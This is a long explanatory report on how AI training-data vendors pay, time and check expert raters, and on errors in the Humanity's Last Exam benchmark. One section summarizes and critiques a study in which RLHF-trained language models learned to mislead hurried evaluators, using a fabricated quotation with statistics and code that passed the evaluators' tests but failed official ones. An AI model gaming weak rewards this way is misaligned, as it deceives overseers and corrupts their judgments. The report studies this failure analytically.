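$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful gives matching answers 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of the items gives them 86% of the time. In the model, these rates don't depend on how close the choices are or whether an expert would agree. The applicant who objects to rejecting hard steps would pass this check by objecting every time.

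However, a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would also pass a self-consistency check, as would someone who consistently misreads the instructions. Liu and colleagues' model leaves out the first case because it assumes that careless labels are random. So self-consistency can't replace gold answers in mathematics, where many steps are either right or wrong, but it would be a useful addition. A rater with low consistency is probably careless. One with high consistency but low agreement has either misunderstood the rule or rejected it, and a manager could ask which.

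Liu and colleagues also find that a company benefits less from checking work when it pays a bonus for passing than when it pays in proportion to measured quality. Both schemes fall short of what the company could achieve if it could see quality directly. Checking four times as many items reduces that shortfall to about a quarter of its original size with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a pass-or-fail bonus.

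### Reviewers and consensus meetings

On harder projects, other raters check the work. Scale AI said in July 2025 that one expert solves each PhD-level problem, and then another solves it without seeing the first expert's answer. If their answers differ, they discuss the problem until they agree, and another person makes a final check.

Having the reviewer solve the problem independently is a good precaution, because people easily approve a plausible answer that someone else has written. But the experts stop being independent when they have to reach a consensus. GlobalLogic raters who worked on Google's AI told The Guardian in September 2025 that the more domineering person tended to prevail in consensus meetings. Some workers' accounts don't show how often this happened or whether it made the ratings worse.

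The problem is probably smaller in mathematics, where a quiet rater can point to the line that doesn't follow. GlobalLogic's raters judged much more varied material. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, the company's "super raters" included writers and teachers who reviewed and rewrote answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. Two of them can have good reasons to rate the same answer differently, with no answer key to show which rating is right.

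Forcing raters to agree also hides useful information. Suppose two raters disagree about which of two arguments is better. A reward model trained on both opinions would learn that the arguments are about equally good. If the developer receives only the agreed rating, the reward model learns that one argument is better, even if the raters agreed only because one of them was more stubborn.

### Models as reviewers

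Vendors have also started to use language models as reviewers. In Scale AI's system, two models solve the problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's solution, they debate, and a third model decides whether the answer and reasoning are correct. On one set of Scale's own expert-level problems, the system caught 82% of the wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model.

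The debate system also wrongly flagged a larger share of correct answers than a single model did, by an average of 29 percentage points across Scale's tests. Scale considers this tradeoff worthwhile, but half the answers in its test sets were wrong, and real work contains far fewer mistakes. Before Scale added the system, human reviewers in the final round flagged 9% of items. At that rate, 1,000 submissions would contain about 90 wrong answers and 910 right ones. If the test results carried over, the system would catch about 74 of the wrong answers and flag at least 264 of the right ones. Most flagged answers would therefore be correct, and the experts who wrote them would have to persuade someone of that.

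Correct answers reached by unusual methods seem especially likely to be among those 264, because the models may not follow the reasoning. Scale's results don't separate familiar methods from unusual ones, so they can't confirm this. After Scale added the system, the share of items that the final reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1%. Better data probably explains most of that drop, though reviewers may also look less closely at work a model has approved.

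*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preference data for training reward models, gives some support for using models in this role. It found models more efficient and reliable than human annotators on math and coding questions, partly because a person may not be an expert in every kind of problem. People also did better with models' help than without it. But different models had strong biases of their own, and a model's bias can affect every task on a project rather than just one human reviewer's queue.

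Scale AI also used its debate system to help experts while they worked. The system pointed out possible mistakes and suggested fixes without giving the answer. Only 15% of the experts engaged with these suggestions. Of those who did, 87% changed a wrong answer to the right one.

### Feedback, removal and appeal

Many raters get much less feedback than that. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025, and only 14% said their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Some said they never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted workers with complaints, so the percentage may not hold for the whole industry.

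About 31% of the respondents had experienced a suspension, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker got a notice in February about breaking community guidelines, wrote to support and received what looked like an automatic reply. The worker got the account back three months later, after sending a farewell message to a favorite manager, who intervened. Another Outlier worker, an expert in business, appealed after someone without that expertise marked an answer down. In this worker's experience, managers often wanted to avoid the work of an appeal and told people to raise their average by doing more good work. An expert who takes that advice will learn to write answers that a non-expert reviewer would accept.

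Surge's platform, DataAnnotation, often doesn't tell workers that it has removed them, according to Dzieza. They log in and find no tasks. One worker found that the support button had stopped working too. He wondered whether he had worked too much or the quality of his work had dropped, and expected never to find out.

RWS is a language-services company that also does AI data work. In *Offboarding for unknown reason*, a post on the company's forum, a rater quotes an email from the company that calls the rater's removal from a project "final with no review or appeal process." The rater reports having spent three months as an auditor on the project and having recently passed another test. If the account is accurate, RWS removed an auditor who could neither find out why nor appeal.

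Companies sometimes give only a general reason for cutting workers off. After Remotasks cut off workers in Kenya in March 2024, its parent company told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaking internal rules. An Outlier worker quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* was also told only that they had been suspended for a policy breach. Some of these decisions may have been justified, but Scale's leaked lists of accidental bans show that vendors make mistakes.

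None of these workers is known to have lost access over a disagreement about reasoning, so their accounts are mainly evidence about working conditions. Still, unexplained removals seem likely to affect how people judge reasoning. Raters who learn that a label was wrong can correct that habit, but if they only see colleagues keep losing access, they have a reason to avoid any judgment a reviewer might question.

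### Why vendors need controls

Without strict controls, vendors would sell a lot of worthless data. Liu and colleagues cite research finding more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, although some of that is presumably honest disagreement. People also cheat. Dzieza describes a retail expert who, after her deadlines shortened, asked chatbots to help her write tasks that would defeat a model. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

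Clients that pay for human expertise don't want experts to submit a chatbot's opinion as their own. In September 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reported that contractors had lost work on ChatGPT projects for using AI. Internal rules banned ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that agencies with more than 10,000 contractors between them check for AI use. With that many contractors, managers can't know most raters well enough to trust them without checks.

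The person who passes an entry test may not be the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training jobs, which gives vendors a reason to check identities repeatedly and monitor raters' screens. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Scale's monitoring of Outlier workers in Europe. Scale rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

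Fraud also explains some of the secrecy. If a vendor tells a suspended rater how it detected a pasted answer, other cheaters will know what to avoid. Explaining a gold answer can also spoil it as a test. But a vendor could explain test questions after it stops using them, or have a second expert look at disputed grades without revealing how it detects fraud. Either would cost money, and the second expert might still side with the rule, but the rater would at least learn whether they were faulted for a careless label or for a different view of good reasoning.

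## What do pay and time limits do to the reasoning that raters approve?

Raters who don't have time to check an argument have to judge it by how it looks. Many raters describe working under this pressure, and at least one experiment found that people with a few minutes per answer approve many wrong ones. It is less certain that tighter deadlines or lower pay make the approved reasoning worse. In the best-known study of such mistakes, everyone had the same deadline for a given task, and the main experiments on pay used much simpler work.

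### Shrinking deadlines

GlobalLogic raters, who earned $16 to $21 an hour working on Google's AI, told The Guardian in September 2025 that the time limit for a task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, and that some tasks allowed only 10. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarizes the Guardian's report, mentions a rater who felt pressed to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She pictured someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and searching Google for the information she was editing.

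Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but doesn't "directly impact" its algorithms or models. If so, a rushed rating would distort Google's measurements without directly affecting training. That could still matter if Google uses those measurements to decide what to fix.

Raters at companies other than GlobalLogic were already working under short time limits in 2023. That year, Bloomberg saw documents that gave raters as little as three minutes to audit an answer from Google's chatbot, according to OSNews. Raters without specific expertise were judging answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that Bloomberg's sources worked for Appen and Accenture, and that some raters earned as little as $14 an hour.

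At Mercor, the retail expert in Dzieza's feature saw her target fall from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. Another worker, whom the article calls Katya, joined a project almost identical to an earlier one. It paid $8 an hour less and allowed the same amount of time, but she now also had to stump the model. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to described a similar trend.

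Pay cuts and tight deadlines may arise because labs often change what they want partway through a job. If the new version takes longer to make, the vendor's cost estimate is too low, and according to Dzieza, the vendor then cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Deadlines can therefore tighten just as the task gets harder, even if nobody at the lab or the vendor wants worse data.

Mercor tracked working time with a program called Insightful. Time the program classed as unproductive could be deducted from a worker's pay, and workers who hadn't typed for a few minutes were prompted to say whether they had been working. This is a poor way to measure time spent checking an argument, which often means rereading a page and thinking about it. Chris, the television producer who objected to being told to use his judgment, switched the program off while he read instructions so that he could get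 through the tasks faster. If a task ran over its target, he turned the clock off and finished it unpaid. He had seen people mention in Slack that a tricky task had taken them too long, and the next day they were gone. Data companies say they need the software to count hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI.

Competition for tasks can also rush people. On Katya's second project, managers released tasks in batches, and everyone worked as fast as they could while a bar showed how many were left. A worker who spent an extra ten minutes on one task could miss out on the next.

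### Pay cuts and pay gaps

In the best-documented pay cut, Mercor told contractors on November 11, 2025, that a project called Musen was ending because its scope had changed. It soon offered them places on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21 (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). Musen was a Meta project with about 5,000 workers at its peak (Wilkins, *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*). One worker who accepted the new contract said the job was functionally the same.

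Mercor justified the lower rate in its emails by promising steadier work and a higher cap on weekly hours. A worker would need about 31% more hours to earn as much as before. But the pay cut was on the Instagram-tagging project, so it is weak evidence about how raters grade arguments.

Specialists can earn far more. In November 2025, Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, quoting Bloomberg, reported that Mercor advertised contracts at $20 to $185 an hour and that Surge offered up to $1,000 for startup chief executives and venture capital partners. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* listed $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

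The rate also depends heavily on the vendor. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that different platforms advertise for roles open to US residents. On December 4, 2026, Surge's rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. In a typical category of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst. Some of that gap must exist because each category includes different jobs. Advertised rates don't show how much work is available, or whether anyone can do it properly in the time allowed.

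Workers may have trouble finding out what others earn. In a February 2025 complaint to the US labor board, a union alleged that GlobalLogic had illegally restricted raters from discussing their pay and had fired one for starting conversations about it (Fortune, 2025). The complaint concerned around 1,800 employees working on Google's AI products.

### Answers outside a rater's field

Raters can also lack the knowledge to check an answer, however much time they have. Until December 2024, guidelines for the GlobalLogic raters who evaluated Google's Gemini told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or math. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes a new version that TechCrunch saw: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note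 that they didn't know the field.

According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, the new rule let raters skip a task only if something essential was missing, such as the full prompt or response, or if the material was harmful and required them to sign a special consent form. GlobalLogic announced the change as coming from Google, so the developer seems to have set this policy and the vendor to have passed it on. One contractor had thought skipping was meant to give the task to someone better qualified.

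Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters are asked to rate only what they understand. That defense is reasonable for judgments about layout but works less well for reasoning. Someone with no medical training can see that an answer about a rare heart condition is well organized and ends in a clear recommendation, but not whether the recommendation follows from the symptoms.

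The rule would do little harm if Google used the note to discount the rater's view of the medicine. But if only an overall score was kept, a tidy answer with a bad inference could get a good grade. Neither Engadget nor Techzine reports which happened. A conscientious non-expert with an hour might look up the condition, but someone with 15 minutes probably wouldn't learn much.

### Why raters cut the checking

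Suppose a vendor pays $20 an hour and expects raters to grade a proof in 15 minutes. The vendor is in effect paying $5 per proof. One rater needs 30 minutes to check every line, and the vendor doesn't pay for time beyond the target. The rater's real hourly pay is

$$\text{hourly rate} \times \frac{\text{target time}}{\text{actual time}} = \$20 \times \frac{15}{30} = \$10$$

To get back to $20, the rater has to save 15 minutes. Reading the problem, filling in the form and writing a justification might take 5 minutes, and the vendor would notice if the rater skipped any of these. So the rater takes all 15 minutes from checking, which falls by 60%, from 25 minutes to 10, while the total time falls by half.

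A higher rate doesn't remove this incentive. A physicist on $170 an hour with the same target would earn $85 an hour by checking properly. That is still good money, but the extra 15 minutes are unpaid, and the physicist could have spent them on another proof worth $42.50.

Better pay could help in a different way, by making the job more worth keeping. Over a 20-hour week, the rater on $20 would earn $400 by skimming and $200 by checking. If the project will last another ten weeks, getting caught and removed costs about $4,000 in future pay, so skimming pays only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the weekly risk of removal. If the project will probably end in two weeks, the loss is $800, and skimming pays if it adds less than 25 points. Vendors that stop projects without warning make their own audits less of a deterrent. If they also remove people for being slow, raters who check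 carefully risk removal too.

Raters don't make every decision this way. Many care about doing the work well, and Chris's unpaid hours show that a short deadline can lower a worker's income instead of the quality of the work. But vendors can't count on raters to work unpaid, especially those who need the money.

A rater who can't check a proof has to judge it by what is quick to see, such as how fluent, long or confident it is. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a text sounded assertive, so they seem to have done something similar even without an unusually short deadline. Raters can also quickly see whether a method is familiar, but this can be just as misleading as a sign of quality.

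A false proof that all horses are the same color shows why. It uses induction, which proves a claim for one case and then shows that each case leads to the next. A single horse is the same color as itself. Now suppose every group of $n$ horses shares a color. In a group of $n+1$, the first $n horses then share a color, and so do the last $n$. These two groups overlap, so all the horses must match. The argument fails only in going from one horse to two, because then the two groups have no horse in common. Nobody would approve this conclusion, but a rater could easily approve the same mistake in a proof of something less absurd, because the proof is laid out like one in a textbook.

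Time pressure could also lead raters to reject good arguments. If a valid proof uses a method the rater has never seen, 15 minutes may not be enough to follow it, so the rater has to approve it on trust or reject it. Under OpenAI's 30-second rule for individual steps, rejecting it might even be correct. Deadlines could therefore lead raters to judge reasoning by how familiar it looks rather than by whether it is sound.

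### Wrong answers that looked right

The first half of that prediction has some experimental support. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), studied what happens when a model trains on rewards that share the weaknesses of human judges. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages and 10 students with programming experience to judge code. The models they trained were small and are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

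Readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, given the passage and the model's argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so readers could only search for relevant lines. They used the full three minutes and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Someone who was always right would have made about $60 an hour, so low pay is a poor explanation for their mistakes.

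Programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, people had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated more strongly with human judgments (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

The researchers then compared judgments of each model's output before and after this training. Where both versions of the model were wrong, evaluators approved far more of the wrong answers after it:

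| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. In the first setting, evaluators' error rate across all judgments rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Evaluators didn't put in less effort. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

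The trained models had become better at giving hurried evaluators what they looked for. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds toward open-access journals, the original model defended the wrong answer with a vague argument. The trained model defended the same answer with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The trained model's wrong programs were often harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

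This is strong evidence that a shortcut can get into a reward and that a model can learn to satisfy it. But it doesn't measure the effect of the time limit, which was the same before and after training. The closest comparison is the answer key for the reading questions, which came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The key shows that careful readers can find the answers, but not how often one of Wen's evaluators would have found them with 15 minutes instead of three.

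Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and argue, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may have caused much of the effect. In the reading task, training cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage. Under these conditions, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learns to write answers that sound correct.

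Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model, the full passages and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while getting worse at the task. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the experiment with human evaluators. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model and instructions, accuracy was close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return. That pattern must therefore have depended at least partly on the model or the instructions.

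Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The critics' point seems right about ordinary training, since a developer would normally give a model the material it was answering questions about. It weakens the programming results less. Training also cut some programming problems short, but Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

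The dispute also suggests that a short deadline would do the most harm when it keeps raters from checking the answer. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on real correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the trouble starts when a reward can't distinguish a right answer from a persuasive one. A rater with three minutes to read a long legal document is in nearly the same position as the reward model that never saw the passage, but a rater can check a short piece of algebra in that time.

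### What more money buys

In 2009, Mason and Watts tested the effect of pay in two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one, workers put traffic photographs in order, and in the other, they solved word puzzles. Workers who were paid more did more work, but not better work. Mason and Watts attribute the unchanged quality to anchoring, meaning that the pay changed people's idea of what the work was worth. Those who earned more thought they deserved more, so they were no more motivated than the others.

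How workers were paid did matter. A quota, which pays for finishing a whole set, produced better work at lower cost than a piece rate, which pays for each item. This fits the proof example, where raising the rate from $20 to $170 left the extra 15 minutes unpaid. Paying raters for a completed check, including the time it takes, might help more than raising the rate and keeping the same target.

Pay can also affect quality by changing who takes the job, which these experiments weren't designed to measure. Mason and Watts's workers were already on the platform and could do the tasks. A vendor that offers $24 an hour for legal work may not attract a lawyer who can spot a bad argument, however hard the applicants try.

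Other experiments found that linking money to results can help. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes a study in which John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared many ways of motivating online raters. Social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect. The two best methods raised the average number of correct answers by almost 0.5 from the control group's 2.08. One penalized raters for disagreeing with others. The other, the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks people to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

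The disagreement penalty's success is good news for vendors whose questions have clear answers, because careful raters will tend to agree. But like gold answers, the penalty could lower the pay of a rater who works through an unusual but valid proof that the others reject. The Bayesian Truth Serum might treat that rater better, because it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if they are rare, but it would need testing on proofs.

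In randomized experiments reported in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not others. They concluded that bonuses help when extra effort can improve the result. Extra effort can improve the checking of a proof if the rater knows the mathematics and has the time. It mostly can't improve a non-expert's verdict on the heart condition, so a bonus for accuracy would do little to offset the no-skip rule. Wen's readers also had a bonus for being right, but effort couldn't get them through a 15-minute passage in three minutes.

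None of these studies randomly assigned raters different amounts of time to check the same reasoning. A vendor could do this fairly cheaply by giving half its raters 15 minutes per proof and the other half 30, at the same hourly pay and with no penalty for using all the time. Some proofs would contain a planted flaw, and others would be valid but use an unusual method. The results would show how many more flawed proofs raters approve, and how many more valid ones they reject, under the shorter limit.

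### Asking a chatbot instead

A hurried rater can also have a chatbot do the checking. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk summarize abstracts of medical papers. They estimated from the summaries and keystroke records that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study, the estimate was about 30% when nobody mentioned chatbots, and roughly half that when the researchers asked workers not to use them and made copying and pasting harder.

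These estimates come from low-paid, anonymous writing tasks in the early days of ChatGPT. The rate could be lower among experts who have to install monitoring software and could lose well-paid work, or higher because chatbots are now much more useful. Some OpenAI contractors lost work for using AI, which shows that the problem exists on current projects but not how common it is. Detection also gives only a rough count, since raters can ask a chatbot on another device and type out its verdict, and those who only choose a label leave almost no text to examine.

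The rater with the 30-minute proof can have a chatbot check it in a minute or two and get back to earning $20 an hour. The label may even be better than one from a rushed person, since the Skywork-Reward-V2 project found models more reliable than human annotators on math and coding. But if the chatbot and the model in training miss the same kind of error, the chatbot will approve the model's bad step, and the label will make that step look as if a person had checked it.

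It is hard to say how much of this comes from deadlines. The retail expert turned to chatbots after her target dropped to three and a half hours, plausibly because of the change. Other people would use a chatbot however long they had, because it saves effort. Vendors set the targets and already record what raters do on their computers, so they could check whether signs of AI use become more common after a deadline gets shorter. If they do, the vendors' own targets would be causing part of the cheating they spend so much effort policing.

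## Do vendors profit from sound judgments of reasoning?

Vendors profit from work that their clients accept. Sound judgments of reasoning help a vendor only if the client can tell them from unsound ones, which is fairly easy when the work is a computer program and very hard when it is legal advice. A vendor may therefore earn more by checking less, even if its managers and raters mean well.

### The contract cycle

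When a developer tests a batch of data and then changes what it orders, as Dzieza describes, the vendor and the raters can both lose money. The developer may end the project, give it to another vendor or, if it was buying chemistry data, keep only the organic chemists. If it instead asks for data that takes longer to make, the vendor's quoted price may no longer cover the cost.

Suppose a vendor charges $300 per task and expects each one to take four hours at $50 an hour. It pays its contractors $200 and keeps $100. Mercor pays out about the same share, two-thirds. If the developer then asks for a justification of every step and the task takes six hours, the contractors cost $300 and the vendor keeps nothing. It can get its $100 back by cutting pay to about $33 an hour or by insisting that contractors still finish in four hours.

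The vendor could also ask the developer for more money, but it isn't in a strong bargaining position. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, in contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and they sometimes shop around. A senior employee of a major data company told Dzieza that a purchase can fall through after the vendor has trained a thousand people for it. Vendors protect themselves by promising raters nothing and keeping more of them on call than they need, since idle contractors cost them nothing.

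This arrangement also discourages vendors from training raters well. If a vendor spends a month teaching chemists to judge incomplete arguments and the developer cancels in the fifth week, the vendor loses most of what it spent. Short instructions and a quick entry test are a safer investment.

### A product that is hard to judge

In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term *credence qualities* for qualities of a product that are expensive to judge even after purchase. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient has the same experience afterward whether or not the appendix was diseased, so recovering well doesn't show that the operation was necessary. Economists now call products with such qualities *credence goods*.

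Judgments of reasoning often fit that description. A developer can see in advance that a vendor's raters have law degrees, but it may need a second lawyer to find out whether a rater was right to approve an argument, and a third if those two disagree. Checking every judgment this way would cost at least as much as buying the data again.

Quality can fall even when vendors are honest. Suppose two vendors bid for the same contract, and one plans to have a second expert check each task. That vendor will charge more and can't easily prove that the checking is worth the difference, so the developer may reasonably choose the cheaper bid.

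Developers have one big advantage over the patient, because they buy thousands of judgments and can test a sample. If about 15% of a batch is wrong, checking 200 random items will usually estimate the error rate to within five percentage points. But the developer needs a checker whose judgment it trusts more than the vendor's.

### Paying for what can be counted

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the related problem of how to pay someone who does several tasks when the buyer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

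In a simple version of the model, the buyer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, and the person doing the work would put some effort into both without extra pay. The best payment for each additional unit of the measured task is then

$$\alpha = B_1 - k\,B_2$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the buyer of one more unit of the measured task, $B_2$ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and $k$ is how much of the unmeasured task the buyer loses for each extra unit of the measured one.

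Suppose a developer values an extra finished task at $300 and an extra hour of careful checking at $200. If each extra task takes half an hour away from checking, the best payment per task is $300 − 0.5 × $200 = $200. If it takes away an hour and a half, the best payment per task is zero, and the developer should pay a flat fee instead. Paying the full $300 would get more tasks finished, but the developer would lose more from worse checking than it gained from the extra tasks.

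Vendors' contracts are mostly confidential, so it's hard to know how many pay by the task. Paying by the hour would remove the reason to rush, but it would reward vendors for working slowly.

### What a stumper measures

When a developer buys stumpers, it pays for questions that a current model fails, and that failure is easy to measure. But a model can fail either because the question is hard or because the vendor's answer is wrong.

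Suppose raters submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have the wrong answer in the key. The model will fail nearly all of those 50, because even a correct response won't match the key. Of the other 950, only those that the model can't solve get through. So as models improve, wrong keys make up more of what the client accepts:

| Share of sound questions the model solves | Sound questions accepted | Questions with wrong keys accepted | Share of accepted questions with wrong keys |
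|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

The raters are just as careful in the last row as in the first, but in practice they might be less careful, because sound stumpers also take longer to find. A linguist who spoke to Dzieza had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 was lucky to manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers on even obscure theories and languages. A rater in that position could be tempted to submit an ambiguous question instead of a hard one, and a vendor paid for each accepted stumper would have to spend money to catch the ambiguous ones.

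A wrong answer key does damage in training when some of the model's attempts match it, because training then makes the faulty reasoning or lucky guess behind those attempts more likely. If none of the attempts match, the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO, and the developer has mostly wasted its money.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

The best public evidence on errors in stumpers comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions that Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The benchmark is meant for comparing models, not training them, and the nearly 1,000 people who wrote the questions were competing for prizes rather than doing assigned work for a vendor. But their questions had to pass the same kind of test as commercial stumpers.

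*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature, describes how contributors first tried their questions on models such as GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer had to stump all the models, and a multiple-choice question had to stump all but one. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices.

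More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models were marked as failing. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and the models were marked as failing all of those, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. The 5% is only an illustration, and contributors probably tried some questions more than once, but a small error rate could become a large one in this way before anyone reviewed the questions.

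Contributors to the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam could win $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a coauthor. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) states that reviewers didn't have to verify a question's rationale, the written solution, if doing so would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* paper omits the five-minute limit but confirms that the organizers didn't expect reviewers to verify every rationale in full.

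That limit made it practical to review thousands of questions. But a question that several leading models get wrong will often take more than five minutes to check, so reviewers could skip the full check on the kind of question the exam was meant to collect.

In 2025, Skarlinski, Laurent and colleagues at FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse builds AI agents that search scientific literature, and it noticed errors while testing them on these questions. It then compared the answers with the literature, using human reviewers and AI tools, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

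The exam's organizers later ran their own check, having several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and letting the question writers respond. They found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate would have been 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range, if they had counted every question on which even one expert disagreed. Most of the difference between 29% and 18% therefore seems to come from how each group handled disagreement.

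Neither approach is clearly right. The organizers found that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper confirming an answer the others doubted. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not be able to confirm. But people who write questions have an obvious reason to defend them. Both groups also had a stake in the result, since errors in the exam make FutureHouse's agents look better and the organizers look worse.

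For the exam as a whole, the organizers recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The students, the organizers and the questions' original authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organizers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the exercise on a new sample, which gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%. Each sample had 200 questions according to the Nature paper, but 300 according to Phan and colleagues.

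### Right answers with faulty explanations

None of those figures measures how often the rationales were sound. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, checked the question, answer and rationale separately for all 2,500 items. It accepted 668 without changes, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many corrections dealt with formatting or the rationale alone, and an uncertain answer may well be right, so the 73% of items that were corrected or left uncertain were not necessarily all wrong.

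Among the items that failed the first check, invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones. In mathematics, 59.6% of these items had a valid answer, but 65.9% had an invalid rationale, so at least a quarter had both. Some of the faults were minor, such as redundant steps or badly written symbols, but the most common fault in the corrected mathematics items was missing information.

These faults don't affect scores on the exam, because graders look only at the final answer. They would matter much more in a set of reasoning traces or graded steps, where the developer is paying for the explanation. If experts competing for prizes and coauthorship wrote this many faulty explanations, a vendor can't assume that its own experts' explanations are sound just because their answers are right.

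After the corrections, models scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had changed. Some of this increase may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used leading models' answers to help find errors, although human experts made the final decisions.

One correction shows how hard it can be to decide which answer is right. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate in a sanity check that uses the same model for both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because the hardware performs the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical rate. An engineer who ran the check on real hardware could easily get the original answer,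 so a developer that bought this question would have to decide whether it wanted the engineer's reasoning or the theorist's.

### Vendors that write the tests

Scale sells training data and also publishes tests that can show developers where they need more of it. Besides Humanity's Last Exam, its website hosts *SciPredict*, which tests whether models can predict the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Zoom's competing *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* describes Scale's ranking as the official one. Mercor publishes the AI Productivity Index, or APEX, which tests models on work from fields such as law, medicine and investment banking. Mercor also recruits experts in those fields to produce training data.

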